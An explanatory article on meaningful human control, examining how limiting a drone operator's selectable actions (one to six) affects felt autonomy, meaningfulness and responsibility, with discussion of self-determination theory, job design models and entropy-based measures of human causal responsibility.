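# Meaningful human control and perceived autonomy: how the number of actions left to an operator affects felt agency and responsibility

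## What it means to have control, to feel in control and to be responsible

When software recommends, filters or carries out actions, a person often stays formally in charge. That person may choose from a long list of possible actions, choose from a list the software has trimmed, or only approve a single proposal. Psychologists, interface designers, philosophers and lawyers all study this arrangement, but they don't always mean the same thing by "control". Some mean what the person can do, some mean what the person feels, and others are asking whether it is fair to blame the person afterwards.

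In the experiment reported in *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an operator supervises a delivery drone that flies itself. When the battery runs low or the wind picks up, a signal sounds and the screen shows six actions: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, or land at a named spot. The operator has seven seconds to pick one. In one version of the interface, all six buttons work. In the others, the software greys out actions it does not recommend, leaving four, two or one. The situation is simple enough to separate four things: the actions available to the operator, her influence on the outcome, her feeling of autonomy or agency, and her responsibility.

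The available actions are the easiest to establish because they are the buttons that respond to a press. Influence is the difference the operator's choice makes to what happens, and counting buttons does not measure it. Suppose that only an immediate landing will save the drone. With six working buttons, the operator can save it or wreck it. If the software disables two of the bad actions, she has four buttons left but can still do either. If the drone will crash whatever she does, six working buttons give her no more power to prevent the crash than one does.

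An operator with a single live button can also press nothing. If pressing saves the drone and waiting crashes it, her only influence is to make things worse. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, describe this kind of refusal as a pseudo-choice, an option that a person can select but that makes no useful difference to the outcome. Good results don't prove that the operator has influence either, because removing options can improve results without any contribution from her. As long as the saving action stays live, someone who presses at random will save the drone one time in six with all the buttons working, half the time with two, and every time with one.

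An operator's sense of control can change even when her available actions and actual influence stay the same. Suppose two operators each have one live button, and the rest are grey. One has worked with the system for months and would have picked that action anyway. The other believes she could have judged the situation herself and resents the grey buttons. Their screens and the effects of their presses are identical, yet they may well give different answers when asked whether they made their own decision. An operator can also feel in control without having any influence. If an engineer secretly disconnected all six buttons and an autopilot happened to fly the manoeuvre she had selected, she could be convinced that she had saved the drone.

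Responsibility comes in three forms. Felt responsibility is the operator's own judgment that she was responsible for an outcome. Attributed responsibility is the responsibility or blame that other people assign to her. Moral responsibility means that she really is a proper target of praise or blame. If the drone comes down on a parked car, the operator may blame herself, and a manager who reads only "approved by operator" in the log may blame her too, but both may be wrong. Her moral responsibility can depend on what she knew, even when the screen, the buttons, her influence and her feelings during the flight are the same. It differs between a case where the altitude reading was false and nobody could have noticed, and one where she had read the fault report that morning and flew anyway.

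### Agency and autonomy as feelings

Two research traditions study the feeling of control and define it differently. The sense of agency is the experience of being the author of one's actions and, through them, of their effects. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes it more briefly as a feeling of control over actions and their consequences. A person can feel responsible for an action but unsure of having caused its consequences. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, give the example of a soldier in a firing squad in which one rifle, by convention, holds a blank. The soldier may doubt whether his bullet killed the prisoner, but he is likely to know whether he pulled the trigger.

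Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that the sense of agency has a third component, the experience of having made the decision, which comes before the movement. On this view, "I chose this option" differs from both "I initiated the movement" and "I caused the effect". The drone operator with one live button still moves her finger and sees the drone land, so her sense of agency over the action and its outcome may be intact even though she had almost nothing to decide. Kong's framework is a proposal, and Kong says there is almost no research on agency over decisions.

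Researchers measure the sense of agency explicitly, by asking people how much control they felt, or implicitly, most famously through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they are. According to Kong, explicit and implicit measures often fail to correlate, so it is risky to treat either as the sense of agency itself. Self-serving bias can also distort explicit reports. Bonicalzi and Haggard cite work by the psychologist Albert Bandura on people's tendency to claim authorship of actions that turned out well and disown those that turned out badly. An operator's report after a crash therefore reflects the outcome as well as the control the interface provided.

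The concept of perceived autonomy comes from research on motivation, especially self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci founded. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (close ties to others). In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2022) describe autonomous action as action with a full sense of volition, endorsement and choice. In controlled action, by contrast, a person feels pressured by a reward, a threat or their own guilt. An earlier review, *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), calls regulation without self-endorsement "heteronomy".

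In Ryan and Deci's theory, a person can follow instructions and remain autonomous. An operator may press the only available button because she fears a fine, because she would otherwise feel guilty, or because she cares about safe flying and accepts that the software's advice helps her do it. The action is the same in each case, but she is more autonomous with each successive reason. Ryan and Deci also distinguish autonomy from independence, since people can willingly depend on someone else. The theory therefore does not imply that having few options must feel like a loss of autonomy, but it does give a reason to expect that it will. In the research they review, offering people choice tends to strengthen their interest in an activity for its own sake, whereas deadlines and close supervision tend to weaken it.

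Experiments on decision support usually define perceived autonomy more narrowly, as a person's report that they can make their own decisions in a task. Faas and colleagues measured it with two statements. One is about whether participants feel "so restricted by the available actions" that they can hardly decide for themselves, and the other is about whether they can decide "independently" how to prevent crashes. Neither covers whether participants endorse what they are doing, which is half of what Ryan and Deci mean by autonomy.

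A person can also have agency with little autonomy. Someone who carries out an order she hates has little autonomy, but she knows very well that she pressed the button. The two are not fully separate, since Bonicalzi and Haggard list obedience to a coercive authority among the factors that change the strength of intentional binding. "Autonomy" also has another meaning in computer science, and an autonomous drone is autonomous only in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that the word there tends to mean a machine's ability to perform complex tasks for long periods without a human.

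### Two senses of "meaningful"

Work psychologists call a job meaningful when the person doing it finds it important or worthwhile. The drone experiment measured this perceived meaningfulness with the statements "The work I do is important" and "The work I do is meaningful". It measured meaningfulness alongside autonomy because of Parker and Knight's SMART model of work design, which describes good work as work that is stimulating, allows mastery, gives autonomy, connects people and stays tolerable. In the model, having choices and control at work raises perceived autonomy, this makes the work seem more meaningful, and motivation and satisfaction follow in the long run. Meta-analyses that Faas and colleagues cite support the links between autonomy and the other variables, but these associations do not by themselves establish the order of the steps.

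Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans keep enough real control over an automated system to answer for what it does. Human oversight is a person's task of monitoring an automated system and intervening when it goes wrong. In the first term, "meaningful" describes the control, not how worthwhile anyone finds the work. An operator whose drones carry medicine might find her job deeply meaningful even if her six buttons are disconnected, while a bored operator with full command of the aircraft might find the job pointless. The first operator would score higher on a questionnaire about meaningfulness, even though the second would do better on a test for meaningful human control.

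### What moral responsibility requires

The word "responsible" has two everyday uses that can obscure the moral one. An operator's job description can make her responsible for a drone in the sense that it is her duty, but having that duty doesn't determine whether she is to blame if it crashes. She can also be causally responsible for a crash without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

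In *Moral responsibility for AI systems*, Beckers describes the common view that moral responsibility has two conditions. The causal condition is that the person's action caused the outcome, and the epistemic condition is that the person was aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. Many philosophers phrase the causal condition as a requirement for control or freedom, and the encyclopedia's entry on computing lists the freedom to choose as a separate condition.

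In the drone case, whether the operator meets the causal condition depends on which outcome is in question. If every action leads to a crash, she cannot have affected whether the drone crashed, but she may have affected where. She could then be to blame for its crashing in a playground rather than an empty field.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes four things a person might need to be aware of to meet the epistemic condition: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. In its example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The drone operator would need to know that the button lands the drone at once, that people are below, that the landing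 could injure them, and perhaps that she could do something else. But ignorance does not always excuse her. If she skipped the training that explained the button, most philosophers would say that she is to blame for her ignorance.

Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires a belief in alternatives, a question that bears directly on an interface with one live button. Neil Levy argues that people deserve blame only if they believed that they had alternatives. Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be blameworthy even if they believed they had no alternative, as long as that belief played no part in their deliberation. The dispute builds on a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones is considering an action, and Black is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of not going through with it. Jones goes through with it unprompted, so Black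 never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons.

Critics reply that either something already guarantees what Jones will do or nothing does. If something does, people who think such a guarantee rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If nothing does, he may have had an alternative after all. The operator's case is also less clear than Jones's, because she can see the grey buttons, while Black stays in the background. Suppose the software leaves only a dangerous landing live. If she would have chosen that landing from all six actions, Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that she can still be to blame. If she pressed the button only because no other button worked, the case for blaming her is much weaker. The number of live buttons is the same in both versions, so it cannot determine whether she is to blame.

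### How experiments record these feelings

Nobody can observe a feeling of autonomy directly, so experimenters mostly ask about it with Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a scale of agreement, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). When a statement expresses the opposite of the quality being measured, researchers reverse the score, which on a seven-point scale means subtracting it from 8. An operator who answers 6 to the statement about feeling restricted therefore gets a 2 for autonomy on that item. If she answers 4 to the statement about deciding independently, her average is 3. These scores are less exact than they look, because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6, and two people who both answer 5 may not feel the same.

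In a between-subject design, each participant does only one version of the task, such as the one with two live buttons, and the experimenter compares the ratings of different groups. In a within-subject design, every participant does all the versions, and the experimenter compares each person's ratings across versions. This removes much of the noise from people who rate everything high or low, so the study needs fewer participants. However, people who have just used six live buttons may judge a single button more harshly than they otherwise would, and they can more easily guess what the study is about.

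Some studies combine between-participant and within-participant designs. Faas and colleagues gave each participant a fixed number of selectable actions but repeated the questionnaire during the session. They compared participants who had different numbers of actions, and also compared each participant's early answers with their later ones. Participants with only one selectable action never used the versions with more, although they could see the five greyed-out actions next to it in every round.

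## The drone oversight experiment: one, two, four or six selectable actions

Decision-support software that removes bad options gives an operator less to think about and fewer ways to make a mistake. But work psychologists have long warned that people with little say over their tasks lose interest in them and may do them worse. Faas and colleagues designed the drone experiment to study both effects. Because the two could offset each other, they asked open questions about the effect of offering fewer actions instead of predicting its direction.

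### Two theories of autonomy at work

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, set out the job characteristics model, in which five features of a job produce three psychological states. Work feels meaningful when it draws on several skills, when the worker completes a whole piece of it, and when it matters to other people. Feedback from the job gives the worker knowledge of the results. Autonomy, which they define as freedom and discretion over scheduling and procedures, makes the worker feel personally responsible for those results. They expected motivation to be highest when all three states are present, because workers find it rewarding to learn that they personally did well at something they care about.

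The model comes with a formula for a job's motivating potential:

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose a drone operator rates her job on scales from 1 to 7 and gives 3 for variety, 3 for identity, 6 for significance, 5 for autonomy and 6 for feedback. Hackman and Oldham's formula multiplies the average of the first three ratings by the other two, so the job scores 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. If the software takes over nearly all her decisions and her autonomy rating drops to 1, the job scores 24. Multiplying the ratings means that important work can't make up for missing autonomy, but Hackman and Oldham's own data didn't support this feature of the formula. Among 658 employees in 62 jobs, adding up the five ratings predicted motivation slightly better than the formula did (correlations of 0.51 and 0.46).

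In *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024), autonomy instead has its effects by making work more meaningful. When an operator loses five of her six buttons, the drones are as important as before, and she still learns whether each one crashed. The older model therefore gives a clear reason for her to feel less responsible but no direct reason for her to find the work less meaningful, whereas the SMART model predicts that she will find it less meaningful.

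The 1976 data had already failed to support this distinction clearly. All five job features correlated about equally with felt responsibility (0.34 to 0.37). With the other features held constant, autonomy had a slightly larger weight for meaningfulness (0.17) than for responsibility (0.14), and Hackman and Oldham acknowledged that autonomy and responsibility were not linked as their model specified. They also found that autonomy and felt responsibility correlated at 0.59 among employees with a strong desire for personal growth, but at only 0.11 among those with a weak one. Faas and colleagues did not measure this desire, so their averages may combine operators who minded having fewer actions with others who hardly noticed.

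All of these figures come from a survey, and people with good jobs may rate every aspect of their work favourably. An experiment that assigns people to different versions of the same job avoids that problem.

### The task

Faas and colleagues recruited 280 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights, with readings such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Half a minute into each video, a signal marked an emergency and the display highlighted the relevant readings. The cause was bad weather, a technical fault such as a dead camera, or an obstacle in the drone's path. Ten seconds later, the six actions replaced the video, and the participant selected one or rejected them all within the seven-second limit. Participants then explained their decisions in writing and learned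 whether the drone had survived. In the practice flight, the drone was heading for some trees and the right answer was to fly higher.

The researchers, not a real AI, decided in advance which buttons to grey out, and in the first nine rounds they always left the right one live. Only one of the six actions would save the drone in these flights, so every additional live button would crash it. In the versions with two and four live buttons, the wrong actions left live were those people had chosen most often in an earlier study with the same simulator. In the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one.

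Participants filled in a questionnaire after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. Besides autonomy and meaningfulness, it covered motivation, with the single statement "I have fun performing the task", and task load, meaning how mentally demanding and how rushed the task felt. It also covered satisfaction, but Faas and colleagues reported only the answers about fun because the two sets were so similar. They excluded four people who did not want their data used and two who had technical trouble, which left 274 participants, just under 70 for each version.

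### Differences between the groups

Faas and colleagues compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all participants on a measure and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If the number of live buttons made no difference, the test statistic H for four groups would average about 3 and exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with group membership.

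| Measure | H | Share of variation | Group with one selectable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 38.35 | 14% | Lower than with two, four or six |
| Perceived meaningfulness | 15.52 | 6% | Lower than with two or six |
| Task load | 30.71 | 11% | Lower than with four or six |
| Decision accuracy | 128.88 | 47% | Higher than with two, four or six |
| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% | Shorter than with two, four or six |

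Faas and colleagues reported no significant difference in motivation between any of the groups, and no significant difference among two, four and six actions on any measure. Having only one action clearly reduced felt autonomy, but the effect was moderate, and most of the variation in how autonomous people felt was unrelated to the number of buttons they had. The effect on meaningfulness was smaller. It fits the SMART model's prediction, but felt responsibility also fell with one action, as the older model predicts, so the experiment doesn't favour either model. Faas and colleagues tested the effect of the buttons on each feeling separately, but did not test whether the work felt less meaningful *because* people felt less autonomous, which is the step that the SMART model adds.

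The effect on accuracy is by far the largest, mostly because of the experiment's design. A participant whose only selectable action was the correct one could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. Rejections were rare. In their later paper on the same experiment, Faas and colleagues list 50 cases in 2,800 decisions where someone deliberately rejected every action, although their discussion gives the total as 44. Of the 50, 22 came from the group with one selectable action. They also report that participants' written explanations showed that they paid attention throughout and did not choose at random. One participant wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path".

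Among participants with at least two selectable actions, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, but they rated their autonomy after seeing how the flight ended, so success may have produced the feeling. Those who had more fun or found the task more meaningful took longer to decide, by roughly a tenth of a second for each point on the scale. They may have thought harder, or bored participants may have hurried to finish.

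### How the effect grew over ten rounds

*AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the FAccT conference version of the study, says that the effects on autonomy and meaningfulness intensified over time. The data show a milder change than this wording may suggest. It could be read to mean that operators with one button feel worse and worse as the work goes on, which would be alarming for anyone planning to employ them for years.

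They come from a linear mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for repeated answers from the same person. The model starts from a baseline, here the group with one selectable action after round 1, and adds a correction for each change from it. For autonomy on the seven-point scale, the baseline is 4.31. Having six actions adds 0.45. Moving from round 1 to round 9 subtracts 0.14. A last term, the interaction, adds 0.43 for people who both have six actions and have reached round 9. The predicted averages are therefore:

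- one action, round 1: 4.31
- six actions, round 1: 4.31 + 0.45 = 4.76
- one action, round 9: 4.31 − 0.14 = 4.17
- six actions, round 9: 4.31 + 0.45 − 0.14 + 0.43 = 5.05

The gap between the groups grew from 0.45 to 0.88, an increase of 0.43. Only 0.14 of that came from a decline in the group with one action, and the decline was smaller than its own standard error (0.15), so it could easily be noise. The other 0.29 came from the group with six actions, who felt *more* autonomous as they went along. The same calculation for every group and questionnaire gives these predictions for perceived autonomy:

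| Selectable actions | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

The gap between one and six actions also stopped growing early. It was 0.95 by round 5, 0.88 at round 9 and 0.94 at round 10. One plausible explanation is that participants with only one selectable action could not know after a single round that every later menu would be the same. Participants with a choice were also learning the task, and getting better at it may have made them feel more in charge.

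Ratings of meaningfulness give more cause for concern. The gap between the groups with one and six actions grew at each questionnaire, from 0.31 to 0.50, 0.71 and 0.85. More than half of the growth up to round 9 came from a decline in the one-action group, whose average fell from 4.96 to 4.72. It fell again to 4.53 after round 10. Faas and colleagues write that participants had started to question the meaningfulness of their role. But 4.53 is still on the "agree" side of a scale whose midpoint is 4, so the average participant with one action had become only a little less convinced that the work mattered. The last drop is also hard to interpret because it followed the round in which every drone crashed. This was the first crash for most people with one action, while those with more actions had already lost several drones.

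### Is some choice enough?

Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove ineffective options without harming autonomy or meaningfulness, as long as the operator keeps some choice. This would be useful in safety-critical work, because an interface could rule out dangerous actions while taking little away from the operator. They also warn that designers could exploit the finding by offering pseudo-choices.

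Averaged over the four questionnaires, predicted autonomy is 4.11 with one action, 4.72 with two, 4.73 with four and 4.91 with six. Going from one action to two adds about 0.6 points, and going from two to six adds about 0.2. The first increase is plausibly the largest because a second action lets the operator make a decision instead of just confirming one.

However, the lack of a significant difference between two and six actions doesn't establish that they are equivalent. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect across the four groups. In a single round, the standard error for a difference between two groups is about 0.25 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of half a point. Sorting results into significant and non-significant can also mislead, as the meaningfulness ratings show. The group with one action differed significantly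 from the groups with two and six but not from the group with four, even though the predicted averages for two and four are almost the same (5.19 and 5.15, against 4.77 for one).

Having two actions may also protect operators' sense of autonomy less than having four or six when something goes wrong. After the crash in round 10, predicted autonomy in the two-action group dropped to 4.36, about halfway between the group with one action (3.85) and the groups with four and six (both 4.79). This is one comparison among many and could be chance, but a study of whether a few actions are enough should examine what happens after failures.

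A bigger problem for the suggestion is that the short menus didn't clearly make anyone safer. The hope is for an interface that improves decisions and preserves autonomy, and no version in the experiment demonstrably did both. One action improved accuracy but reduced autonomy. Two and four actions preserved autonomy, but over the nine rounds they were not significantly more accurate than six. Faas and colleagues call this surprising. The way they built the menus may explain it. Their models of accuracy imply roughly the following success rates, next to what a participant would achieve by pressing live buttons at random:

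| Selectable actions | Random pressing | Round 1 | By round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 48% | 62% |
| Four | 25% | 46% | 60% |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 61% |

In round 1, participants with two selectable actions did no better than chance. Their one wrong option was a mistake that many people had made in the earlier study, and the greyed-out options were mostly ones that few people would have picked anyway. Offering fewer actions did help at the start, when participants with six were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two. This difference was significant but had disappeared by round 9. Software that greyed out the tempting mistakes instead might improve accuracy and still leave people with a choice, but the experiment didn't test this.

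Each flight also had only one right answer, which limits the conclusion that "some choice is enough". The options removed from the shorter menus would all have led to a crash. In many jobs several options are acceptable, and people choose among them by their own priorities or style. A drone pilot might prefer a slow, safe landing to a quick one, for example. Removing one of two good options could feel quite different from removing a bad one. The conference paper describes the six-button version as "full-human control", but those participants could not steer the drone or do anything not on the menu. The study therefore compares short menus with a slightly longer one, and provides little evidence about how any of them compares with flying the drone directly.

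The simulated AI was also perfect for nine rounds, which no real system is. But software that offered a single action and was right nine times in ten would still have beaten the participants with a choice, who saved the drone at best about seven times in ten. It would beat skilled pilots less easily, if at all. Perfection could matter more for how operators feel. They may tolerate a single button that always works but not one that sometimes crashes the drone, since they would see the mistake coming and be unable to correct it. The only data on this come from round 10, when autonomy in the group with one action was at its lowest.

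Finally, the participants were almost certainly not drone professionals, and they used the system for only about ten minutes. Faas and colleagues speculate that restrictions would bother trained pilots more, while trained overseers may be used to intervening only occasionally. They also expect a loss of meaning to reduce motivation over months, as the SMART model predicts, but the experiment provides no evidence for this. Participants faced ten emergencies in a row, whereas most of a real overseer's day is uneventful. Boredom might make a single button feel even more pointless, although having any button at all might feel important when a rare emergency occurs.

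### When more options stop helping

If two options are nearly as good as six, would sixty be worse? Research on choice outside the workplace gives a partial answer. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 North American studies comparing people who could choose something about a task with people who could not. Choice increased intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.41 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding larger effects were more likely to be published.

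Patall and colleagues expected a moderate number of options to work best, because people may not feel that they have chosen when there are too few options and may feel overwhelmed when there are too many. The estimated effect was largest with three to five options, at 0.38, compared with 0.20 for two and 0.26 for more than five. But the differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a best number is weak. In these studies, as in the drone experiment, even two options had a larger effect than none.

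Other comparisons in the meta-analysis help to explain the drone results. Choice had about half as much effect on adults (0.25) as on children (0.55). It had no effect (−0.01) in the five samples where participants received a reward unconnected to their choice. Faas and colleagues paid everyone who took part, which could be one reason why having more buttons didn't make the task more fun. Choice also made a bigger difference when the people without it knew which alternatives they were missing (0.36, against 0.24 when they didn't), though this gap is not significant in the more cautious of Patall and colleagues' two statistical models. Participants with one live button in the drone experiment knew what they were missing, because the other five were on the screen in grey. An interface that showed only the recommended action might reduce operators' sense of autonomy less, but it would hide the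 restriction from them.

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis offered choices with no right answer, such as which puzzle to work on. Choosing seems to please people less when they are trying to get something right. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, describe an experiment in which people who picked an option were more satisfied than people who were given the same option when the choice was about pleasure, but not when it was about usefulness. Choosing a manoeuvre to save a drone is about usefulness, so it is less surprising that satisfaction and fun were the same in all four groups.

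In another experiment that Botti and colleagues review, choosing raised satisfaction when people could tell which options were better, and otherwise made no difference. They compare people who can't tell to a game show contestant who is free to open any of three doors but has little sense of control over which prize she gets. A novice drone operator who has seven seconds to pick one of six actions, and doesn't know how much wind a drone can withstand, is in a similar position.

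The best-known evidence that too much choice can backfire comes from the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. In their experiments, passersby were more likely to buy a product when they saw 6 varieties than when they saw many more. Students given 6 topics for an optional essay were more likely to write one, and wrote better essays, than students given 30. More options mean more trade-offs and more chances of regret. But Botti and colleagues also cite work in which people enjoyed looking through larger assortments more than smaller ones.

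The longest menu in the drone experiment had six actions, the same number of options as the small menus that worked well for shoppers and students in Iyengar and Lepper's studies. It is therefore unsurprising that six actions did not reduce autonomy. Unlike shoppers, however, drone operators cannot take their time, and task load was already significantly higher with four actions than with one. Faas and colleagues did not test a much longer menu, but thirty possible manoeuvres with seven seconds to choose could well overwhelm an operator.

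## Felt responsibility compared with actual influence on the outcome

In the tenth round of the drone experiment, some actions looked plausible but none could save the drone. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and the system's developer were for the crash. No participant could have prevented it, so differences in actual influence can't explain any difference between the groups' ratings.

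### Who felt responsible for the unavoidable crash

The answers differed a great deal. Faas and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with the single statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and repeated it for the system and the developer. They also asked about causal involvement (for example, "I could have prevented the drone from crashing") and knowledge (for example, "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone"). They used the same test as for autonomy.

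| Rating | H | Share of variation | Group with one selectable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% | Lower than with two, four or six |
| Own causal involvement | 58.58 | 21% | Lower than in the groups with a choice |
| Own knowledge | 18.56 | 7% | Lower than in the groups with a choice |
| System's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% | Different from the group with six |
| Developer's responsibility | – | – | No significant difference |

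The number of available actions accounted for 36% of the variation in felt responsibility and 14% of the variation in perceived autonomy. As with autonomy, responsibility ratings differed between people with one action and people with several, but did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six.

The paper is inconsistent about how participants rated the AI. According to the abstract, judgments about the AI did not change between the groups, yet the results include a significant effect. Faas and colleagues describe it as ratings that "varied more" with one action than with six, which leaves the direction unclear. In the discussion they add that participants in all groups held the AI and the developer equally responsible. The safest reading is that restricting the number of actions had at most a small effect on how responsible people held the AI. Participants with one action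 felt less responsible, but they did not simply shift that responsibility to the AI or its developer. They rated each party on a separate scale, so a lower rating for themselves did not require a higher rating for another party.

The statement "I could have prevented the drone from crashing" was false for everyone, but participants with a choice of buttons had good reason to believe it. In each of the first nine rounds, one of their live buttons had saved the drone, so when the tenth drone crashed, they would naturally conclude that they had pressed the wrong one. Participants with only one live button could see that they had no real alternative, so their answers were closer to the truth, although they knew no more about the crash than anyone else.

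Guilt about drones lost in earlier rounds may also have affected the answers of people with several actions. Participants answered these questions only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Every button in the last round of Faas and colleagues' study was a pseudo-choice, so no group had a meaningful choice about the crash they were rating. The paper nevertheless concludes that "participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice". The result fits the idea that people felt responsible when they *seemed* to have a choice. Designers might therefore make operators feel responsible by offering pseudo-choices, at least once, if the operators' earlier choices had been real.

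### Influence as a share of uncertainty

In the last round, the operator had no influence over the crash. Operators usually have some influence, and comparing it with how responsible they feel requires measuring it.

One measure of responsibility reflects how close a person's action came to making the difference. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the action to become decisive. Suppose two overseers both press an emergency stop when one press would have been enough. Each press would have been decisive only if the other overseer had not pressed, so N is 1 and each overseer's responsibility is 1/2.

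Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider this measure of limited use for designing systems, because it looks back at one known set of actions. A designer needs to know how much the human will contribute on average, across many future situations. The two engineers propose this definition instead:

human causal responsibility = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

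Z is the action that the human and the machine finally carry out between them. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

An action that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and one as unpredictable as a coin toss has 1 bit. H(Z | automation) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows all of the automation's sensor readings, conclusions and recommendations. In the model, this uncertainty can come only from the human, so Douer and Meyer count it as the human's contribution.

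Suppose an alarm monitors a machine on a factory line. On 100 occasions when the machine might have a fault, the alarm sounds 50 times. The operator stops the machine after 45 of those alarms, and on 5 of the 50 occasions when the alarm does not sound.

- She stops the machine 50 times out of 100, so someone who knows nothing about the alarm faces even odds: H(Z) = 1 bit.
- Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded can predict her action nine times in ten: H(Z | alarm) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.
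- Her causal responsibility is 0.47 / 1, or 47%.

Her responsibility would be 0% if she always followed the alarm and 100% if she paid no attention to it. The percentage is easy to misread because she departed from the alarm only 10 times in 100. Entropy rises steeply once behaviour stops being perfectly predictable, so departing from the alarm 1% of the time already gives her a responsibility of 8%, and departing 25% of the time gives 81%.

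The formula measures how independent an operator is of the automation, not how well she uses that independence. An operator who decides by tossing a coin gets 100%. One who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates gets 0%, because her actions can be predicted perfectly from the alarm. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases in their own calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how reliable the automation is.

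### How much influence each extra button adds

A free choice among n equally likely actions carries log₂(n) bits, and no choice among n actions can carry more. The same formula gives the largest share of influence an operator can have over the drone's manoeuvres. Suppose the operator uses all six actions equally often over many flights, so that H(Z) is 2.58 bits. An observer who sees the menu knows which n buttons are active, but if the operator is equally likely to press any of them, the observer still has log₂(n) bits of uncertainty about which one it will be.

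| Selectable actions | Information in the choice | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 bits | 0% |
| Two | 1 bit | 39% |
| Four | 2 bits | 77% |
| Six | 2.58 bits | 100% |

The table leaves out the option of rejecting every action. With that option included, a choice with one live button could carry up to 1 bit, but participants in that group rejected the action so rarely that their choices carried only about 0.2 bits.

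By this measure, each additional action available to the operator gives them more influence, and going from two actions to four adds as many bits as going from one to two. Felt responsibility rose between one action and two but did not increase significantly after that. Participants may have been judging something closer to whether they had a choice at all.

However, these bits measure influence over the manoeuvre, not the crash. In the tenth round, a participant with six live buttons fully controlled whether the drone climbed or landed, but could not prevent the crash. Because the crash was certain, its entropy was zero, and there was no uncertainty to attribute to anyone.

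*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer measure for robots and vehicles that share space with people. It counts only feasible actions, which are those that don't lead to a collision. The measure compares the number of feasible actions one party leaves another with the number it would have left by moving as social norms lead others to expect. Suppose a pedestrian would have had 80 feasible actions if a robot had kept to its path, but has 20 after the robot cuts across. The robot's responsibility for the pedestrian's path is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75, and the pedestrian's is 20 / 80 = 0.25. A pedestrian with no feasible action left has no causal responsibility for the collision.

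This measure gives very different results for the drone experiment from those in the table. In each of the first nine rounds, every menu contained exactly one action that worked, so greying out other actions removed no feasible ones and all four groups were equally responsible. In the tenth round, no menu contained a feasible action, so nobody was responsible. The two measures disagree about the first nine rounds because entropy includes the power to crash a drone as influence, whereas George and colleagues count only the ways of avoiding a crash. Feasible actions are the better guide to whether someone could have prevented harm, while entropy is the better guide to who determined what the drone did.

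### Having the final word and little influence

The number of available actions limits how much an operator can influence the outcome, but a sensible operator's actual influence may be far below that limit. Douer and Meyer illustrate this with a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human decides whether to fire. She can always overrule the system, but her share of the influence on the outcome depends mainly on how well she can tell targets from non-targets compared with the machine. If the machine's ability is more than twice hers, her share falls below 20%, because a rational person would mostly follow its advice. If it is more than three times hers, her share is close to zero.

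The calculation gives the same result whether the weapon fires only after the operator approves or fires unless she vetoes, because she has the same information in both cases and so makes the same decision. The calculation leaves out time pressure, which could matter a great deal to someone with seconds to veto.

The operator's influence on the outcome also depends on her priorities. If she considers hitting a civilian far worse than the designers did, she should rely less on the machine's advice, even when it is better than she is at recognising targets. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, where the machine has three times her ability, her share of the influence is less than 10% when her priorities are similar to the designers', but 40% to 50% when they differ greatly.

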